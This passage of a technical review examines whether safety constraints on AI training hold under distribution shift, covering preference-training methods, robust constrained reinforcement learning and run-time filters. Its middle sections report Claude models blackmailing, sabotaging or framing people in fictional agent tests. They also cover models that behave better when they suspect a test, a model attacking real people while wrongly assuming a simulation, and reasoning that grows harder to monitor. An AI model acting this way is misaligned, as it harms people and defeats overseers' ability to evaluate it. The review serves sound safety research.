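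The curriculum presents the preference pairs from easy to hard. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training has three stages, and the model from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. The curriculum cut the average rate of harmful responses on the three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. On held-out pairs from the training data, however, average ranking accuracy was similar, at 86% for ordinary DPO and 88% for the curriculum. On prompts designed to defeat refusals, the curriculum cut the share of attempts that produced a harmful response from 37.4% to 20.9%.

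All these rates are probably too low. When two of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, they found that 13 of the 100 that GPT-4o-mini had judged safe were harmful. Kumar and colleagues describe the underestimates as mild, but if 13% of all the curriculum's responses judged safe were harmful, its true rate would be about 22% instead of 9.9%. The true figure could be lower, because the checked sample included responses from untrained models, on which such mistakes may be more common.

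### One training set and four new benchmarks

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and tested them on four other benchmarks. Two automated judges, MD-Judge and a safety model from NVIDIA, classified each response as harmful or harmless. The table gives the share of LLaMA-3-8B's responses that each judge classified as harmful, with MD-Judge's figure first. ShaPO is the researchers' method.

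| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | ShaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | 67.5% / 24.7% | 26.6% / 14.4% | 1.1% / 0.1% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 54.6% / 12.4% | 14.2% / 7.8% | 0.5% / 0.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 65.1% / 19.9% | 23.1% / 10.3% | 1.9% / 0.1% |
| SaladBench | 73.1% / 23.3% | 31.6% / 19.8% | 1.1% / 0.1% |
| HarmBench | 87.5% / 23.5% | 41.0% / 28.5% | 0.5% / 0.0% |

As measured by MD-Judge, DPO cut harmful responses by 61% on the familiar benchmark and by 53% to 74% on the new ones, so its effect carried over well. However, the rate of harmful responses that remained varied widely. A 27% limit, which the model met on PKU-SafeRLHF, would also have held on Do-Not-Answer and HH-RLHF but not on SaladBench or HarmBench. A limit on the absolute rate can therefore fail on new prompts even when training is just as effective on them.

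DPO reduced the share of harmful responses on HarmBench from 87.5% to 41.0% when MD-Judge scored them, but increased it from 23.5% to 28.5% when the NVIDIA model did. A developer who checks a harm limit on new prompts therefore has to use the same judge as in training, and needs evidence that the judge is reliable on those prompts.

ShaPO is designed to make safe behaviour less sensitive to small changes in a model's weights. At regular intervals, training shifts the weights most closely linked to safety in the direction that increases the training loss most. The next update is calculated from these shifted weights but applied to the original ones. The version in the table also uses the cost model released with Safe RLHF to score the training pairs, but it has no budget or multiplier.

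Most of the improvement over DPO came from Dr.DPO, an existing variant designed to cope with unreliable preference data. Averaged over the four new benchmarks, MD-Judge's figure was 28.8% for DPO and 3.7% for Dr.DPO. Adding the cost model to Dr.DPO reduced the figure to 2.3%, and adding ShaPO's weight shifts reduced it to 1.3%. Adding the weight shifts to ordinary DPO without the cost model reduced the figure only from 28.8% to 26.3%.

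These near-zero rates don't measure how useful the models remained, because a model that refused every request would also score zero. Kumar and colleagues tested for over-refusal, and their curriculum models refused about 1% or less of the harmless XSTest prompts.

### From chat training to acting as an agent

A model may also meet a new kind of task. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or took other harmful actions when working as agents in fictional tests. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers concluded that this had left a gap, and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI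 a name other than Claude.

Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
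| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two datasets gave the same result on these tests but differed in separate automated audits. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, whereas the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, so the effect of training carried over from conversation to the model's own actions.

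The type of data was not enough on its own. Claude revised each response in the advice dataset to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. During reinforcement learning, misbehaviour in the agent tests also fell faster when the researchers made some of the chat tasks more varied by adding unneeded tools and a wider range of instructions.

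Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

These experiments used no harm budget, and most used supervised fine-tuning, although the researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The tests also cover only a few scenarios. The results still matter for constrained training because a multiplier responds only to cost measured on training tasks. If those tasks resemble one narrow kind of dilemma, measured cost can fall almost to zero while behaviour on other tasks hardly changes.

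Models can learn different values from the same safety training if they were first trained on documents about different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where they trained models on documents about the values each model was meant to have before fine-tuning them.

### When a model suspects a test

Claude Sonnet 4.5's good results may have another explanation. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the model scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised that they were tests. The account by Kutasov and colleagues could also be true, since training on thousands of artificial dilemmas could teach a model to recognise such dilemmas. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic researchers tried to suppress this awareness in a pre-release audit by steering the model, which means altering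 its internal activity as it runs.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, reports a small experiment in which models could take a tempting but forbidden shortcut. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and one added line, which peralice had chosen as the most revealing from an earlier study, and the post calls the findings very tentative.

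Such behaviour can make a cost measured in training misleading. Let c_s be a policy's average cost when it suspects a test and c_u its average cost when it does not. If it suspects a test in a fraction a of training episodes and a fraction b of episodes in use, then

cost in training = a·c_s + (1 − a)·c_u

cost in use = b·c_s + (1 − b)·c_u

and the cost in use is higher by (a − b)(c_u − c_s). Suppose the shortcut rates are 7% with suspicion and 34% without, and the budget allows 10%. A policy that suspects a test in 90% of training episodes has a measured rate of 9.7%, within budget. If it suspects a test in only 10% of episodes in use, its rate there is 31.3%. The true gap could be larger, because Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the episodes without the added line.

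Constrained training does not directly reward a model for distinguishing tests from real use, because a violation incurs the same cost in every training episode. But if the model treats every training episode as a test, training provides no evidence of how it behaves in what it treats as real use. In that case, a is 1 and c_u disappears from the measured cost, so the multiplier settles at a value that depends only on how the model behaves when it treats an episode as a test.

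Anthropic has published figures that relate to a but not to c_u. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audits found strong signs of test awareness in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A transcript counted if readings of the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, the audit results are hard to interpret. If audits found misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, the rate without test awareness could in principle be as high as 44%, since the model might otherwise have misbehaved in all of the 43% that showed awareness.

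Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, because the model may decide that nobody real will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In replays of the test, the model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. When suspicion makes behaviour worse, c_s may be higher than c_u, and the measured cost may overstate the cost in use. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model appears to think the situation is simulated.

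To estimate c_u, a developer has to identify the episodes in which the model did not suspect a test. The obvious way is to read the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

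Hidden suspicion would make the developer's estimate too low. Suppose the model silently suspected a test in half of the episodes with no written suspicion. At the shortcut rates above, the average across all episodes with no written suspicion would be 20.5%, compared with 34% when the model believes the task is genuine. This is one reason Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to develop monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly.

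## Can training make a constraint hold under distribution shift?

Training can make a constraint hold under a shift that the developer anticipates, though this usually lowers reward. There are four main methods, and none guarantees that the constraint will hold in conditions outside the range that the developer chose or sampled.

| Approach | Main price | Shifts it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Train to a tighter budget | Less reward under ordinary conditions | Those that raise cost by more than the margin |
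| Meet the budget in every model of a chosen set | Caution, and a much harder optimisation problem | Any model outside the set |
| Train on more varied data | Collecting or simulating the data | Conditions unlike the added data |
| Adapt the policy in use | A cautious start, and measuring cost in use | Tasks unlike those sampled in training |

### A tighter budget

If no cost is negative and no prompt becomes more than ρ times as common, average cost can rise by at most a factor of ρ. Training to a budget of d/ρ therefore keeps average cost within d after the shift. In the chat example, hazardous prompts rise from 10% to 50% of all prompts, so ρ is 5 and the training budget falls from 0.02 to 0.004. The smaller budget cuts compliance with hazardous prompts from 20% to 4% and raises λ to about 9.18.

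Each refusal that replaces a compliant answer loses 6 points of reward. On the training mix, the average loss is 0.1 × 0.16 × 6 = 0.096. Refusing every hazardous prompt would lose 0.12, so protecting against a fivefold rise loses 80% as much reward as total refusal. The developer gives up this reward even if the shift never happens.

A tighter budget still limits only average cost. A policy could meet it while always complying with hazardous prompts that lack alarming words, because those prompts add only 0.001 to average cost in training. That policy would fail if users dropped the alarming words.

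For agents, the necessary margin may be larger than the budget. In the earlier example of Lobel and Parr's bound, a 0.1% change per step in the dynamics could add up to 9.0 to discounted cost. A developer with a budget of 5 would have to train to a budget of −4, which no policy can meet. The bound is this large because it covers every policy, including those the change would barely affect.

### Meeting the budget in every model of a set

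A robust CMDP replaces the general margin with a separate worst-case calculation for each policy. The developer specifies an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics, and the problem becomes:

maximise min over P in U of J_R(π, P), subject to max over P in U of J_C(π, P) ≤ d

Here J_R(π, P) and J_C(π, P) are the policy's expected reward and cost under dynamics P. A policy that meets the budget under the worst dynamics in the set meets it under all of them.

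The set can be a short list, such as a dry floor and a wet one. It can also be rectangular, meaning that the next-state probabilities vary independently for each state and action, often within a fixed distance of the training dynamics. A program can efficiently calculate a policy's worst case over a rectangular set by working backwards through the steps. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that without some such structure, even this calculation can be NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

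Rectangular sets can make policies too cautious. A real floor may be wet or dry throughout, but a rectangular set also includes a floor that is slippery only where the robot needs to turn.

For a chat model that gives one response, the set contains prompt distributions. If hazardous prompts may make up anything from 10% to 50% of traffic, cost is highest at 50%. The robust constraint then allows the model to comply with at most 4% of hazardous prompts, as the tighter budget did.

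A broader set of allowed distribution shifts can give more protection. Suppose the set allows 40% of the probability to move to any prompts. If the policy always complied with one rare hazardous phrasing, the worst-case distribution would put all 40% on that phrasing, and average cost would be at least 0.40. To keep average cost within 0.02, the policy can comply with each hazardous prompt at most 5% of the time. The robust constraint therefore limits compliance on every hazardous prompt, but training can enforce it only on the prompts it can find.

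### Why the Lagrangian argument can fail

In an ordinary CMDP, a fixed multiplier λ combines reward and cost into the single reward r − λc, and the agent maximises its total in one environment. In a robust CMDP, the worst dynamics for reward may differ from the worst dynamics for cost. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* that the total reward and total cost then come from different environments. Combining them does not give the return in any single environment, so the usual proof of strong duality no longer applies.

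*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* gives a two-state example of the resulting gap. The states could be a robot's workbench and its charger. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at the bench but must also spend enough time at the charger. At the bench, it either stays or tries to leave, and each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. From the charger, it always returns to the bench on the next step. The worst case for reward is 75%, because the robot then spends less time at the bench, and the worst case for charging is 25%.

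With γ = 0.5 and a required discounted charging time of 1/9, the best policy tries to leave 47% of the time and earns 1.70. The lowest value of the dual function is 1.73, which the robot could earn if it tossed a coin at the start of each episode and then either always tried to leave or never did.

In an ordinary CMDP, a single policy could reproduce the coin toss's visit frequencies. Here, no single policy can match both the coin toss's reward under the first worst case and its charging time under the second, because matching the reward requires trying to leave 42% of the time and matching the charging time requires 47%.

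If only the prompts shift, the robust problem stays convex for a chat model that gives one response. Under any one prompt distribution, average reward and average cost are linear in the response probabilities. Worst-case reward is the minimum of these linear functions across distributions, so it is concave, and worst-case cost is the maximum, so it is convex. Strong duality then holds if some policy is strictly within budget under every distribution. Agents lose this convexity because their actions affect which states they visit.

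Even when strong duality holds, policy-gradient training can also stop at a policy much worse than the best available. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues constructed a problem with two possible dynamics, in which a change of action would improve the objective in one environment but worsen the constraint in the other. Training stops because the two effects cancel out. By their theorem, the resulting shortfall in the penalised objective is at least 18.6 points at γ = 0.99.

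### Methods that avoid the multiplier

The 2024 paper's remedy was the epigraph form. The algorithm picks a target reward y and looks for the policy that minimises

max( y − J_R(π), J_C(π) − d )

where both totals are worst cases. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within budget, and the algorithm tries a higher target. Otherwise it tries a lower one. Each update follows the gradient of whichever term is larger, so training never adds two conflicting gradients.

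The researchers originally presented this as the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP, but an erratum now states that the main result is incorrect. Their proof assumed that the gradient method could stop only at a global optimum. The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues disproves this assumption with a counterexample that has three states, two actions and two possible dynamics. Gradient steps that start at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 stay close to it, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1.

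Finding a near-optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard even with a rectangular uncertainty set, according to the erratum from Kitamura and colleagues. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every robust CMDP, with or without a Lagrange multiplier. The problem may still be easy for particular robots or vehicles, but a developer can't assume that a policy is near-optimal just because training has converged.

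The rectified method, RRPO, also works without a multiplier. After estimating the worst-case reward and costs, it takes one of three steps:

1. If a constraint fails by more than a set tolerance, it updates the policy to improve that constraint.
2. If the constraints hold but reward is below the target, it updates the policy to raise reward.
3. If both are satisfactory, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

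After T updates, the saved policy's reward falls short of the optimum by at most a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest total-variation distance between any two models in the set, for any state and action. The tolerance for constraint violations has the same form. The researchers added the term proportional to c after a public review exposed an error in their proof.

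More training does not reduce the c term, so a developer who widens the set to cover more shifts gets a weaker guarantee. Because of this term, RRPO is not guaranteed to get arbitrarily close to the optimum, which is how the result can be consistent with the hardness proof. RRPO's guarantee also assumes accurate worst-case estimates and a policy that keeps visiting every state.

In a small grid world, RRPO learned a longer route that stayed safe on slippery ground. CRPO, which switches between raising reward and cutting cost, trained without the uncertainty set and took a shorter, riskier route. When the researchers raised gravity by 20% in a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO's policy had a much lower cost than CRPO's. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method while staying within the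 limit. All three are small control problems, and the researchers chose the changes in conditions themselves.

### Uncertainty about the score

A robust CMDP lets the dynamics vary but usually treats the cost function as known. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, instead trains a policy against the worst scoring function in a set. In principle, that set could contain every cost model that fits the annotators' labels reasonably well. The policy would then gain less from errors in any one cost model.

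The paper's language-model experiment did not test this idea. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-70m, under a Safe RLHF-style budget of zero. The "uncertainty set" was the range of the Lagrange multiplier, from zero to a cap, so the experiment amounted to ordinary constrained training. The reward and cost models stayed fixed.

Over five runs, the penalised objective fell and then levelled off. This shows that training settled, but not that average cost was within budget. The experiment also included no shifted prompts. The convergence theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the uncertain parameter, and the Lagrangian is linear in λ.

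### Wider training data

Domain randomisation gives the agent a different simulated environment in each episode. For example, earlier work on robot hands varied surface friction and joint damping (mentioned in Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026, *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*). The equivalent for a language model is to add unusual or adversarial prompts to the training set.

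More varied training data does not guarantee that the budget holds in each condition, because low costs in one can offset high costs in another. Suppose 10% of prompts are hazardous in one half of the chat model's training data and 50% in the other. The overall share is 30%, so a budget of 0.02 lets the model comply with 6.7% of hazardous prompts. If traffic later reaches 50% hazardous prompts, the average cost rises to 0.033, well over budget. Applying the budget to each half separately would limit compliance to 4%. This is the robust solution with a set of two models.

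Adding prompts can help more when the policy relies on a superficial cue, such as alarming words. When only 1% of hazardous training prompts lack such words, correcting the policy's mistake on them barely improves the training objective. Raising that share to 20% increases the improvement to about 0.03, and always complying with those prompts would use up the entire budget. The incentive to correct the mistake is then much stronger, but only for the kinds of wording that the developer thought to add.

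Direct measurements of how much better a constraint holds with wider training data are harder to find. The clearest is SafeVLA's comparison of training in simple homes with training in hazard-filled ones. Safe RLHF's red-team rounds are weaker evidence because the researchers changed more than the prompts between rounds.

### Adapting from a policy known to be safe

Another approach is to adapt the policy after conditions change. Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm adapts it to each new task, their term for an environment with its own dynamics, reward and cost. If its assumptions hold, the algorithm stays within the budget while it learns.

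In simulation, the algorithm samples many tasks and keeps a smaller collection that lies close to nearly all of them. It learns a near-optimal policy for each task in the collection, and one cautious policy that meets the budget with room to spare on all of them.

On a new task, the algorithm begins with the cautious policy alone. It then selects the learned policy with the highest predicted reward as a candidate and mixes the two. At the start of each episode, the agent follows the candidate with probability α and the cautious policy otherwise. If the cautious policy is m below budget and the candidate is at most e over it, the mixture is within budget when αe ≤ (1 − α)m, or

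α ≤ m / (m + e)

In the chat example, a policy that always refuses has m = 0.02, and one that always complies has e = 0.08, so the candidate can handle up to 20% of conversations. The candidate's true cost is uncertain at first, so the algorithm starts with a pessimistic assumption. With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, α first rises to no more than about 5%. As the measured rewards and costs confirm the predictions, α rises towards 1. If the measurements differ from the predictions by more than chance and the known training error can explain, the algorithm discards the candidate and tries another.

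The guarantee covers only the expected cost of the mixture, so an episode in which the agent follows the candidate may still be dangerous.

The proof also requires a single policy that is safe, with a margin, on every possible task. Always refusing might qualify for a chat model. Such a policy may not exist for insulin dosing, because a cautious dose for one patient could be dangerous for another.

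The new task must also come from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and the simulated tasks must cover that distribution finely. At γ = 0.9, the distance between a task and its nearest neighbour in the collection may be at most 1/1,538 of the safety margin. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln C, where δ is a chosen error level and C is the number of tasks needed to cover the distribution. If C is 100 and δ is 0.001, this probability is at least 93%, but the algorithm first samples ln²(δ)/δ² tasks, or about 48 million.

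Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm in a 7 × 7 grid where the agent's moves sometimes went in a random direction. The noise level varied from 0 to 0.5 across tasks. The cautious policy was the best one for the highest level, 0.5, so it was safe at every lower level too.

On ten new tasks, the algorithm lost about half as much reward while learning as the best alternative. All the methods stayed within the cost limit, but all started from the same cautious policy, so the experiment is stronger evidence of faster learning than of greater safety. The guarantee would not cover a noise level of 0.6, and the researchers leave distribution shift to future work.

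Tomashevskiy proposes changing the constraint before conditions change. In the driving version, one network summarises each episode's traffic conditions, and another forecasts conditions for at least ten future episodes. The system then makes a low estimate of the car's clearance from other vehicles and rejects plans that leave too little room. It had substantially fewer collisions, including at levels of change outside the training range. However, the method assumes that conditions follow a predictable pattern, so a sudden, unprecedented change could make the forecast wrong.

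### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

A developer may not be able to write down the new constraint. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning it from examples of good and bad behaviour. Their CMDP framework infers a reward and a set of costs from these examples, adjusts a multiplier for each cost and reduces the CVaR of violations. They argue that the learned constraints generalise robustly to new domains and adversarial inputs.

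The experiment tested a much simpler system. An agent crossed a 5 × 5 grid described in short sentences such as "You are in room (x, y)". The reward was known in advance, and a fixed penalty weight of 0.5 replaced the adjustable multipliers. In the basic version, the learned constraint was a table with one number for each position and move, not a rule in natural language. After 100 rounds of training, the researchers added a second danger zone.

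The table gives averages over ten trials, before and after the change. An episode can contain several violations.

| Agent | Safe success rate | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no constraint | 16% / 19% | 1.76 / 2.59 |
| Basic, hand-written constraint | 21% / 21% | 1.10 / 1.86 |
| Basic, learned constraint | 21% / 23% | 0.83 / 1.52 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 30% / 29% | 1.34 / 2.18 |
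| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 90% / 90% | 0.08 / 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20% / 20% | 0 / 0 |

Of the three basic agents, the one with the learned constraint had the fewest violations, but its violation rate still rose by 83% after the change. The differences between these agents are uncertain because results varied widely between trials.

The version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations but reached the goal only 20% of the time. With a hand-written constraint, the same model succeeded 90% of the time and rarely entered a danger zone. The learned constraint probably made the agent too cautious to finish the task.

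Neither version shows that the constraint generalised. After the second danger zone appeared, Chua and colleagues continued training with new demonstrations that marked it as dangerous, so the agents were relearning the constraint. The basic version couldn't have generalised, because its table stored a separate number for each position and move, so learning that one square was dangerous changed nothing for the others. The experiment also included no adversarial inputs. Testing generalisation would require stopping training before the change and measuring violations in the new danger zone without showing the agent any examples of it.

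## Can checks at run time keep a system within its limits?

Checks at run time can stop many violations that training doesn't prevent, but they can't guarantee that a system stays within its limits on unfamiliar inputs, because the checks may fail on those inputs too.

A run-time check examines the actual response or proposed action and can block it, whereas a multiplier used only in training has no effect after deployment. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of the chat model's harmful answers, reducing the average cost from 0.02 to 0.002. If hazardous prompts then rise from 10% to 50% of traffic, the average cost rises to 0.01, which is still within the budget of 0.02. Without the filter, it would reach 0.10. This assumes that the filter still blocks 90% of harmful answers in the new traffic.

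According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), robots need run-time checks even after constrained training because the policy may still propose unsafe actions and because a valid plan may become unsafe while the robot carries it out. Constrained training remains useful because it reduces how often the checks have to intervene.

### LARA: a calibrated penalty without fine-tuning

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA) applies the Safe RLHF objective to a model whose weights stay frozen. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, describe a procedure with three steps:

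1. The model generates several responses to each of a set of calibration prompts, and reward and cost models score them.
2. The program uses these scores to estimate the dual function that Huang and colleagues minimise before fine-tuning. Its slope never falls as λ rises, so a binary search can find the λ that minimises it.
3. For each new prompt, the model generates several candidates and the program returns the one with the highest r − λc.

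The researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails training split, with 20 responses to each. To allow for differences between calibration and deployment prompts, they resampled this calibration set 10,000 times, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. The table shows how the budget affected Llama-3.2-3B with 20 candidates per prompt.

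| Budget | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | infeasible |

LARA met every feasible budget, but no multiplier could meet −5, because the method can only choose among responses the frozen model already gives.

The researchers overstate the theory when they describe the multiplier as exact for this kind of selection. The theory describes a policy that samples responses with adjusted probabilities, not one that always returns the top-scoring response. In the chat example, λ = 7.39 gives 20% compliance with sampling. If the model instead returns the top-scoring response, any refusal outscores any compliant answer, so it complies only if all 20 candidates do, about once in a million hazardous prompts. Real scores vary much more than in this example, and the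 costs in the table are close to the budgets.

On 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, the cost and reward models released with Safe RLHF rated LARA's selection the best of the methods that leave the weights frozen. They rated it more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, but Safe RLHF still had the best balance. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed whether λ was zero, the calibrated value or higher. The researchers attribute this to GPT's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the released models. The researchers may be right, but the evidence for LARA's safety gain still depends on learned cost models.

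The calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the experiment did not test distribution shift. A single λ has the same weakness at run time as in training, because the correct value depends on the share of hazardous prompts. The researchers chose a high percentile to guard against such mismatches, but resampling the same prompts can't measure how much λ would change for a different population of prompts. However, a developer who notices the shift can recalibrate LARA without retraining the model.

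### A budget for each response

LARA limits average cost, so harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead treat the writing of one response as a CMDP in which each token is an action. Their method, InferenceGuard, keeps track of how much of the response's budget remains:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ, starting from z_0 = d

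Here c_t is the safety cost of the latest token, and dividing by γ accounts for discounting. Without discounting, costs of 4, 5 and 3 would reduce a budget of 10 to 6, 1 and then −2. Once z reaches zero, the response receives an infinite penalty. Any policy with a positive probability of exceeding the budget therefore has an infinite expected penalty, so a policy with a finite expected penalty must stay within budget with probability one, or "almost surely".

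The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the program finds the best one. In practice, the program replaces infinity with a large number and searches. It samples 128 or more continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the most promising quarter and extends them. A small network can help by predicting from the model's internal state whether a partial response will end within budget. If every continuation fails, the program tries once more with different tokens. If that also fails, it continues with the ones it has, so it can still return an over-budget response.

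The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, and a response counted as safe if its total cost was at most 10. Beaver-7B-v3 is the final Safe RLHF model.

| Model and method | Safe | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B alone | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, best of 500 with λ = 5 | 52.2% | 6.04 | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 alone | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
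| Beaver-7B-v3, best of 200 with a fixed penalty | 85.8% | 6.61 | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

Alpaca still went over budget in 9% of its responses, so the search can fall short of the theorem's guarantee. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so even the 100% result could include harmful responses that the model scored as safe. The researchers leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat safety training, to future work.

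Later methods address some of these problems. *Safety Game* (2025) adds a safe default response to the candidates for every prompt and caps risk relative to that default, so the program always has an acceptable option. *C-SafeGen* (2026) divides a response into claims and checks each one during generation, going back when a claim fails. The operator can trade strictness for speed, and at the fastest setting the method becomes ordinary decoding.

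### Safety layers for robots

For a robot, a check can use geometry instead of a learned harm score. The safety layer in *VLSA* encloses the robot's gripper and the obstacle in ellipsoids and calculates the distance h between them. A control barrier function is a measure like h that is positive in safe states and limits how quickly the robot may approach the boundary. Here the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −10h

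When the gap is 10 centimetres, it may close at no more than 1 metre per second. At 1 centimetre, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−10t), so a gap that starts positive never reaches zero. If a proposed action obeys the rule, the program leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the program substitutes the closest action that does.

In 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, the layer raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Success rose partly because there were fewer collisions, which often knocked objects over and hid the target. The layer took only 0.356 milliseconds per step to make its correction.

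The remaining 31% of episodes had collisions despite the theorem, which assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. A vision-language model first names the most critical obstacle, and another model locates it. The program then discards the farthest 20% of the points from depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid to the rest. Each step can fail, and discarding points can make the obstacle appear too small. The layer also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm may hit something.

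A correction can cause distribution shift. For example, a correction that avoids an obstacle may lift the arm to a height rarely seen in training, where the policy behaves erratically. This may explain why success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3%, even though collisions became much less common.

### Wider margins for a bounded shift

When people or vehicles are moving nearby, the robot also needs a safety margin around their predicted positions, which conformal prediction can supply. Suppose a developer has 99 past prediction errors and wants 90% coverage. She uses the 90th smallest error as the margin, C. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is within C at least 90% of the time.

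Rahaman and colleagues widen this margin to allow for a shift of limited size. In their experiments, prediction errors can move by at most ε, so the margin becomes C + ε. If C is 0.5 metres and ε is 0.2 metres, the vehicle plans around a margin of 0.7 metres. The correction would be different if some cases could change arbitrarily. If 5% could, the developer would need the 95th percentile of past errors instead of the 90th. If 10% could, no finite margin would guarantee 90% coverage.

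To keep ε small, their program measures current conditions, such as traffic density, and uses a generative model to produce prediction errors typical of those conditions. The margin only has to cover the difference between generated and real errors. The guarantee holds if this difference is at most ε and the planner can find a permitted plan at every step. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data collected under the same conditions or, if no such data exist, under the most similar ones.

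The test used a simulated corridor with two moving obstacles and ten shifted conditions. The widened margins met the 90% target in all ten, with almost no collisions. Without widening, the margins often failed, although frequent replanning prevented many collisions. Five of the conditions were new to the generative model, but four of these lay between conditions it had learned from, so the test gives little evidence about larger or different shifts.

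Planning may also be too slow. With 500 to 1,000 generated errors, it took up to half a second per step, while a step in the simulation lasted 0.125 seconds.

### Do run-time checks solve the problem?

A good enough run-time check would keep the system within its limits even if the policy were unreliable. But the check has to work on the same unfamiliar inputs as the policy, and the filter, obstacle detector or prediction model may also fail on them.

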